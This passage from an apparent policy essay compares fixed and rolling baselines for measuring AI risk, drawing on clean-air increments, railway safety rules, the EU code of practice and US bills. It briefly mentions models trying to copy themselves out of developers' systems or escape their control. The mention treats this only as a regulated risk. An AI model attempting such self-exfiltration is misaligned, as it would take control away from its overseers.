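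Suppose the baseline in an area is 4 micrograms, which makes the ceiling 8. The first factory adds 3. A second factory that would add 2 cannot get a permit, because only 1 microgram of the increment is left. Its owner can install better filters, build elsewhere, or persuade the first factory's owner to pollute less. If the baseline rolled forward after every permit, the second factory and every later one would each get a new increment of 4 micrograms.

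This system puts the burden on the latecomer. States can divide an increment in other ways, but they usually allocate it first come, first served, which rewards speed more directly than a rolling baseline does. A cap on total AI risk would be just as hard on cautious latecomers, as in the earlier example of a 2% ceiling.

The Act reduces this problem by requiring every large new plant to use the best available control technology, even if plenty of the increment remains, so the first factory can't use up the allowance through needless pollution. An AI regulator could combine a cap with a similar requirement for safeguards and reserve part of the allowance for later developers.

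Setting the baseline date also caused problems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set a single national date, August 7, 1977. In a 1979 decision published by Justia, a federal appeals court held that the law tied the baseline to the first permit application in each area, so neighboring areas can have different dates. Pollution from small sources that arrive before an area's date becomes part of the baseline and uses up none of the increment. Stensvaag (2005) called the way these dates arise "random" and "chaotic". An AI baseline tied to a calendar year, like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI use for weapons, avoids this problem.

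The law, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *Subpart I*, also lets state governors exclude some temporary pollution from construction and the increase caused by new sources outside the United States, so the air can become dirtier than the ceiling implies. Regulators setting a national cap on AI risk would similarly have to decide whether to count foreign models. If they did, a careless foreign release could use up the allowance of every domestic developer, but if they didn't, the cap would no longer limit the total risk.

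The increment also covers rule changes for existing plants. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, if a state's revised plan would make the air dirtier than the baseline, the state must show that pollution will stay within the increment. The equivalent for AI would be to count the added risk against a developer's increment when it weakens the safeguards on a model that is already available. Company frameworks seldom include a running total of such added risk.

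Air pollution is much easier to measure than AI risk. Instruments can measure the particles, and computer models can estimate each factory's share from its emissions, the height of its chimney and the weather. Even so, thirty years after Congress created increments, EPA (2007) was still proposing to clarify how to calculate their use. No instrument measures the risk of a pandemic, so developers could dispute every entry in an AI risk budget. An open-weight model would also take up part of the budget permanently, whereas a factory that exceeds its share can cut its emissions the next year.

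### Why old plants stayed open

Congress placed the strictest requirements on new plants and on old ones that made major changes. Other existing plants could keep operating under weaker rules, which spared their owners the cost of refitting them. The exemption was supposed to matter less as these plants wore out, but it gave owners a reason to keep them running, because a replacement would have to meet the new standard.

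Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, found that stricter regulation of new plants raised the average age of American electric utilities' equipment between 1969 and 1983. They did not find a statistically significant effect of that aging on emissions. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that the act's rules discouraged factory owners in New York State from modifying existing plants in the 1980s and did little to make dirty plants close sooner.

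A rolling baseline gives existing AI models a similar exemption, because it covers only the risk a new model adds. If new models need expensive safeguards and old ones don't, a developer has a reason to keep selling an old model or to describe its next one as a minor update. This could especially hurt a cautious follower, which would pay for safeguards while its rivals sold older models without them.

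The delay is likely to be shorter in AI. A power plant can run for fifty years, whereas customers want better models every few months and would soon leave a developer that didn't provide them. Open-weight models are an exception because users can keep running them for as long as they like, without the developer having to keep them in service. The lesson from power plants therefore doesn't apply well to them. For closed models, a regulator could remove the exemption by requiring developers to bring old models up to the new standard by a set date.

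### Railways and the choice of reference

European railways use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the overall level of safety, so a new line may do worse on one hazard if it compensates on others. The number of lives the principle has saved is difficult to estimate, because signals, brakes and tracks have improved for many other reasons.

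GAMAB, like a rolling baseline, compares new systems with existing ones, but it has a reputation for keeping standards high. The difference depends partly on which existing system is the reference. Suppose a country has three railway lines, with 2, 5 and 8 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers. The table shows the highest death rate allowed for a new line under three versions of the rule. It also shows how that limit would change if a very safe line opened with a rate of 1, or if a dangerous one opened with a rate of 12 despite the rule.

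| Reference | Limit now | After a line with a rate of 1 opens | After a line with a rate of 12 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest line | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of all lines | 5 | 4 | 6.75 |
| Most dangerous line | 8 | 8 | 12 |

A limit based on the safest railway line can only become stricter, and a careless operator has no effect on it. If the limit is based on the most dangerous line instead, one careless operator loosens it for everyone, and improvements by others have no effect. The best available control technology requirement for new factories works like the first row, because a cleaner plant gives regulators a stricter example for the next applicant. OpenAI's clause on rivals' weak safeguards is closer to the last row, but slightly stricter because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival.

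Any of the three rules would have prevented the dangerous line in the last column from opening if a regulator had applied it, since even the weakest allows a maximum of 8. So a comparison with the worst existing system will loosen standards only if somebody can enter without passing the test. Railway operators need permission before they carry passengers, but many AI developers can release a model without permission, and others can then use that model as their reference. Part of GAMAB's good record may come from the railways' permission requirement.

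The EU's rules for assessing changes to railways also restrict which system can serve as a reference. The system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today, so an old line that regulators now merely tolerate could not be used. The EU's code of practice for AI applies a similar idea to models that resemble a safe reference model.

In AI, the equivalent rule would compare each new model's safeguards with the best ones on a model of similar ability. Developer C's filters would then set the standard for B, and A's carelessness would not excuse any other developer. The rule would reward caution, because when one developer invented a cheap and effective filter, its rivals would have to adopt something as good. But it would require B to install good filters even where they prevent little misuse, so it would not measure marginal risk. The purpose of that requirement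 would be to keep the standard in place for the next, more dangerous model.

GAMAB also compares rates, which suits railways because twice as many equally safe trains may have twice as many accidents, but they usually also carry twice as many passengers. But the victims of a biological weapon may not have used the AI model that helped to make it, and they would gain nothing from that model being as safe per user as an earlier one.

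Finally, a comparison with the best existing system cannot be used to judge the first model with a new dangerous ability, because no similar model exists. The EU's railway rules let an operator estimate the risks of a new system directly when no suitable reference system or code of practice covers them. Railway engineers can base such estimates on decades of accident records, which the developer of the first AI model with a new dangerous ability would lack.

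## How laws and proposed rules choose the comparison

Few AI laws mention a baseline, but each needs a way to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. If a law compares models with the current state of the art, the heaviest duties fall on the leading developers. If it uses a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed level of ability, later developers face the same duties as the first, at least on paper.

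### Europe's moving definition

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They explain that the Act's definition of systemic risk mainly concerns risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This measure changes as the most advanced models improve. The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a fixed threshold.

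Because the definition includes models that match the leaders, it burdens the leading group rather than the first mover alone. If A, B and C released similar models within a few months of one another, all three would have the same duties. But if a fourth developer, D, released an equally capable model two years later, when the leaders were far ahead, it would not meet the definition, even though its instructions for making a weapon would work just as well. If the law had made A, B and C install good safeguards, D's unprotected model would add nearly as much danger as if their models did not exist.

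The computing threshold would still cover D's model unless the European Commission raised it. The drafters asked the Commission to update the threshold and to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. They had assumed the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. A small regulator has good reason to concentrate on a few companies, but raising the threshold frees older kinds of models from the rules without making them safer.

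### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

The code also has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its developer can skip outside evaluations, six-monthly updates to the report it sends the EU's AI Office, and publication of a summary of that report. The developer must still look for new ways the model could cause harm. It must also run benchmarks showing that the model is no more capable than the reference, both in general and in the dangerous area, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, it must know of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

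A reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. Second, the company relying on it must be able to see enough of its design, abilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

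The visibility condition matters most for A, B and C. The code assumes that a company has enough visibility into its own models and into any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. B would rarely have that information about A's closed model. If A's release were plainly careless, B could not use the model as a reference at all, so it could not cite it to justify a careless release of its own. The provision therefore lets followers discount almost none of their own models' risk because of a rival's release.

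The clause mainly helps a company that releases several models of its own. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Simeon Campos of SaferAI calls the clause broad and gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it has much less to do for those two.

The code also seems to prevent the chains of comparison that weakened the FDA's 510(k) route. An AI model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process, so it should not qualify as the next reference. This would stop a developer from moving far from a fully assessed model through a series of small steps, each compared only with the last. The exception for models released before July 2025 resembles the FDA's acceptance of devices from before 1976, but it matters less every month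 because only models about as weak as those early ones can benefit.

If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could download it in the first week.

### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The security rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) use a true rolling baseline. Developers must protect their models against theft and leaks, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar provision. Both make sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Since the best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a few months, a leading model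 could become exempt within a year of its release.

The exemption is wider than this reason justifies. The same security rules also cover sabotage by insiders and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. A better open model elsewhere doesn't make such an attempt less dangerous. The code's other rules still require the developer to keep the risk of losing control acceptable, so this danger remains at least partly regulated. The exemption also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and its developer might still claim the exemption.

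Small changes in wording can alter which models a rule covers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, applies the security measures to models that are "not inferior to those of at least one" open-weight model. Read literally, this covers any model at least as good as the weakest open-weight model, which includes nearly every model. The code exempts any model that is worse than the best open-weight one. METR probably meant the same thing, but a company that copied the sentence would have promised much more than the code requires.

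### What the code leaves to developers

The code's standard for safeguards moves in the opposite direction. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If C invents a cheap and effective filter, A and B may have to match it. A careless developer cannot lower this standard, just as a careless railway operator cannot lower a rule based on the safest line.

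The code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company. A company must define measurable levels of risk, include a safety margin, justify its criteria and go ahead only if its model meets them. It could write a comparison with rivals into those criteria, and the code lists market analyses of other models' capabilities as one way to gather information. But the AI Office would receive the company's full framework, and every update must come with a record of what changed and why. A switch from a fixed to a rolling baseline would therefore be harder to hide than it is under the voluntary frameworks.

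The criteria apply to risks "stemming from the model", so no company has to add its own risk to everyone else's. The code comes closest to tracking total risk where it requires companies to tell the AI Office how a model changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a training technique that would make powerful models cheaper for others to build.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how much testing the EU can demand in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a required test must be informative enough to be useful, no more burdensome than an equally good alternative, and not clearly excessive for what it reveals. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the model does well.

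For hacking ability, the cheap test could be HonestCyberEval, which directs the model to the section of code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to break into real systems. One that succeeds would go on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of a security expert, and perhaps to CyberGym, which covers more flaws but needs more computing power. Under this approach, A, B and C would all get the expensive tests because their abilities are equal, regardless of the order in which they arrived. However, Mougan and colleagues also want regulators to weigh the burden against a developer's size, so a small follower might get less testing than a large first mover with an equally dangerous model.

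### State laws in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses computing power and revenue to set its scope. Neither law singles out models that go beyond the state of the art, so neither places a formal burden on a developer for moving first.

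SB 53 contains a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general model behind chatbots. To show that information was already available, B can point to a textbook or a website, but not to A's chatbot. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, but if somebody posts A's answers on a website, B could argue that the website is a source other than a model.

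California's standard for safeguards is looser than Europe's. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A consensus is likely to be nearer to the industry's average than to its best, so C's new filter would affect A and B only after most of the industry had accepted it. The developer also chooses its own risk thresholds. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

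Congress could replace these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

### The federal bills and the White House review

A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It repeats California's exclusion of information available from sources other than a foundation model, but it also limits the weapons risks it covers to "assistance that is not publicly available", which the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarizes as assistance "not otherwise publicly available". If A has published an open-weight model that helps people build a weapon, B could argue that the same help from its own model is publicly available and so outside the law. The exclusion suggests that Congress would not want rivals' models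 to count, but the phrase "not publicly available" doesn't rule them out, so a court might have to choose between a fixed and a rolling baseline.

No such comparison applies when a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. This fits the arithmetic well, because these risks overlap less than the risk from a weapon recipe does.

The bill's central test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A fair assessor would have to use the same baseline for both. Suppose A's and B's models are identical, and either one alone would bring 12 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Against a fixed baseline, each has a net benefit of 2 units. Against a rolling baseline that already includes A's model, B's model adds no harm and no benefit, apart from any gain from competition. B could make its model look excellent only by counting all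 of its benefits but just the harm it adds to A's.

The July bill also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold like this can in practice burden the first mover. Suppose A needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a dangerous ability, and a year later better methods have cut the requirement to a third. B can then build an equally dangerous model with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and stay outside the law. The bill requires a review every two years that considers improvements in efficiency. Such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official in charge may only raise it.

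By December 2026 Congress had three main proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. If approval were required, the first mover would probably wait longest, as makers of new kinds of medical devices did, even if the formal standard were the same for everyone.

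In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary reviews of new frontier AI by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Developers can legally decline, so the review places no legal burden on them. The practical burden falls on the companies that agree to take part, and if careful companies are more likely to agree, they bear most of it.

### Four kinds of limit

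None of these laws limits total risk, but several proposals would. The proposals' effects differ most when one developer has good safeguards and another doesn't. In the earlier example, A's model would add 6 units of harm by itself and B's would add 9. Suppose that C's filters have cut its harm from 10 units to 2, that the three apply in the order A, B, C, and that the limit is 7. The table shows the total harm in two cases, one where only the most dangerous model matters and one where the harms add up.

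| Where the limit of 7 applies | Total if only the worst model matters | Total if harms add up |
|---|---|---|
| Each release, rolling baseline | 9; all pass | 8; B fails |
| Each model, fixed baseline | 6; B fails | 8; B fails |
| Total risk from all models | 6; B fails | 6; B and C fail |
| Rise in total risk per year | 6, then 9 when B enters in year two | 6, then 8 when C enters in year two |

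Only the ceiling on total risk keeps harm below 7 in both columns. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued for a stable threshold of this kind. Its 2026 edition, cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warned that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

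Where only the worst model matters, C passes under the ceiling because its filters keep it from adding to the total. Without them, it would raise the total to 10 and fail. Under the rolling baseline, C would have passed with or without the filters. But where harms add up, A already uses 6 of the 7 units allowed, so C fails even though its model has a third of the risk of A's. The first come, first served rule for clean air causes the same problem. A regulator could make A reduce its risk before C enters.

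The more basic objection is that nobody can measure the total well enough to know when it reaches 7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a regulator that wanted to keep the true total below 7 would stop at an estimated 3.5. That would keep out A as well as B and leave only C on the market. A wide margin therefore favors developers with strong safeguards, but it also blocks models that would have been acceptable.

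### Limiting how fast risk may rise

A limit on the yearly rise gives the public and its defenders time to prepare. In the example, B has to wait a year if only the worst model matters, and C has to wait if harms add up. The main objection is that an allowance renewed every year puts no upper bound on the total rise. An allowance of 7 units a year permits a rise of 70 units over ten years.

That changes if defenses remove some of the danger from existing models each year, for instance by repairing the software flaws that those models can exploit. Suppose developers add 7 units every year, and defenders remove a fixed share of the total before the next year begins. The total stops growing when the amount removed equals the amount added. If defenders remove half each year, it levels off at 7 ÷ 0.5, or 14 units. If they remove a fifth, it levels off at 35, and if they remove nothing, it keeps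 rising.

The rule makes much more sense for cyberattacks, where fixes can spread within weeks, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine may take years and a recipe stays useful. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits apply to capabilities, which are easier to test than risk. But a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example if its developer publishes its weights.

### Reporting against both baselines

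The easiest reform is to make developers report marginal risk against both a fixed and a rolling baseline, which goes further than Alaga and Chen's call for openness about baselines. If only the worst model matters and C has no filters, C would report 10 against the fixed baseline and 1 against the rolling one. The fixed figure shows that C's model is the most dangerous of the three, and a regulator could get the true total by adding up all three developers' rolling figures.

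However, reporting both figures does not add a limit on risk or change the burden on A. The rule would also have to specify which figure decides whether a model may be released. Otherwise, C could publish both and defend its release with the figure of 1. Even so, publishing both would make it much easier to notice if a company used the fixed figure when it was first and the rolling figure when it was late.

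### Sharing the cost of evaluations

Some of the first mover's burden is unrelated to its model's risk. Mougan and colleagues distinguish the cost of designing an evaluation from the cost of running it. A has to pay both, because no test yet exists for the new ability, while B and C may be able to reuse A's test. Suppose the design costs 6 and each run costs 1. If B and C reuse the test, A pays 7 and they pay 1 each. If all three shared the design cost equally, each would pay 3. This is also the Shapley division, since all three use the same test.

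Sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which the EU code already encourages, would reduce the penalty for going first without weakening anyone's safeguards. It would not limit total risk, and if the shared test missed a danger, every developer that relied on it would miss it too. The leading developer might also design a test that suits its own model. A public body could pay for the design and collect a fee from every developer that used the test. For the most serious risks, a second, independent test would be worth some duplication.

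### Scrutiny scaled to distance from the frontier

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, proposes the rule that most openly puts the heavier burden on the first mover, because it scales testing to how an open model compares with the best closed models. In the example, a developer whose open model matched A's closed model would face standard tests in the month after A's release. If A's next model then moved the frontier far ahead, a newcomer with an equally capable open model would face only light tests.

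GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability, so a scale based on distance from the closed frontier might have called for moderate or light testing. Yet it seems to have added more danger than Mythos Preview, because anyone could download it and its safeguards were weak. Distance from the closed frontier is a poor guide to added risk when the closed models are well protected. A rule that is lenient to trailing models also benefits Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

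The rest of the framework is stricter. It recommends suspending a release that crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, regardless of where the frontier is. It also treats an open-weight model as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because users can remove its safeguards and retrain it. Developers should therefore test what a well-funded attacker could make of the model, and periodically review whether accumulated releases call for a different threshold.

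The framework places a model in the red zone when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. Better defenses can therefore justify a higher threshold, which seems right. A rival's release does not improve those defenses, so it should not raise the threshold. If developers followed these parts of the framework, the frontier would affect how much they test a model but not whether they may release it. The main weakness is that the framework is voluntary, and a developer that wants to release can make a generous estimate of society's resilience.

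### Open-weight releases and their predecessors

A stricter proposal applies only to open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to judging a new open-weight release only against earlier ones. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth after the first could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the first, and nobody can withdraw any of them. The paper recommends choosing an appropriate base case before calling an increase "minimal" or "substantial". A base case without AI, such as an internet search, would stay roughly the same from one release to the next.

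This rule would put the same burden on every developer of open models, whatever order they release in. It would limit each model's risk but not the total risk from many models. The main objection to it comes from the gpt-oss case. When several open models already have nearly the same ability, refusing another may prevent very little harm and deprive people of a cheaper or more useful tool. The word "only" allows a compromise in which the comparison with earlier open models counts as evidence but cannot excuse a model that is above a fixed limit.

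### When some developers ignore a fixed standard

Every fixed standard has drawbacks if some developers ignore it. In the earlier release game, a follower with full safeguards lost 2 while a careless leader kept 10. If the leader's model is open and attackers can easily use it, the follower's filters also prevent little misuse. A ceiling on total risk has a further problem. Suppose A ignores the limit of 7 and publishes a model that carries 10 units of risk. The total is already too high, so a strict regulator would refuse every later release, even C's filtered model, which adds no risk. A regulator that allowed any release adding no risk would be back to using a rolling baseline, and would have to allow an unfiltered copy of A's model as well as C's.

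A regulator could avoid this by keeping two tests. The first would require each new model to stay below a fixed limit on its own, regardless of what A had done. The second would use the total to determine how urgently the government should act against A or strengthen defenses. C would pass the first test with its 2 units, and the copy of A's model would fail with its 10. This would still keep the makers of such copies out of a market that A has already entered, and it may prevent little misuse today. But it would prevent a second and third developer from building a business on weak safeguards before the next, more dangerous model arrives.

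The cost falls if A cannot keep all of its 10. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, so a careless foreign developer can lose customers there, though Europeans could still download its weights. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people. If A expected to pay 7 of its 10 in fines and damages, it would keep 3, which is less than the 4 it would earn by going first with full safeguards.

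If neither enforcement nor liability can reach A, the case for some relief is stronger. But the company that benefits from the relief should not be the one that grants it. A regulator could check A's model, allow weaker filters only for the one kind of misuse that A's model already makes easy, and set an end date for the exception. Under OpenAI's present clause, OpenAI checks the facts itself and the exception has no end date.
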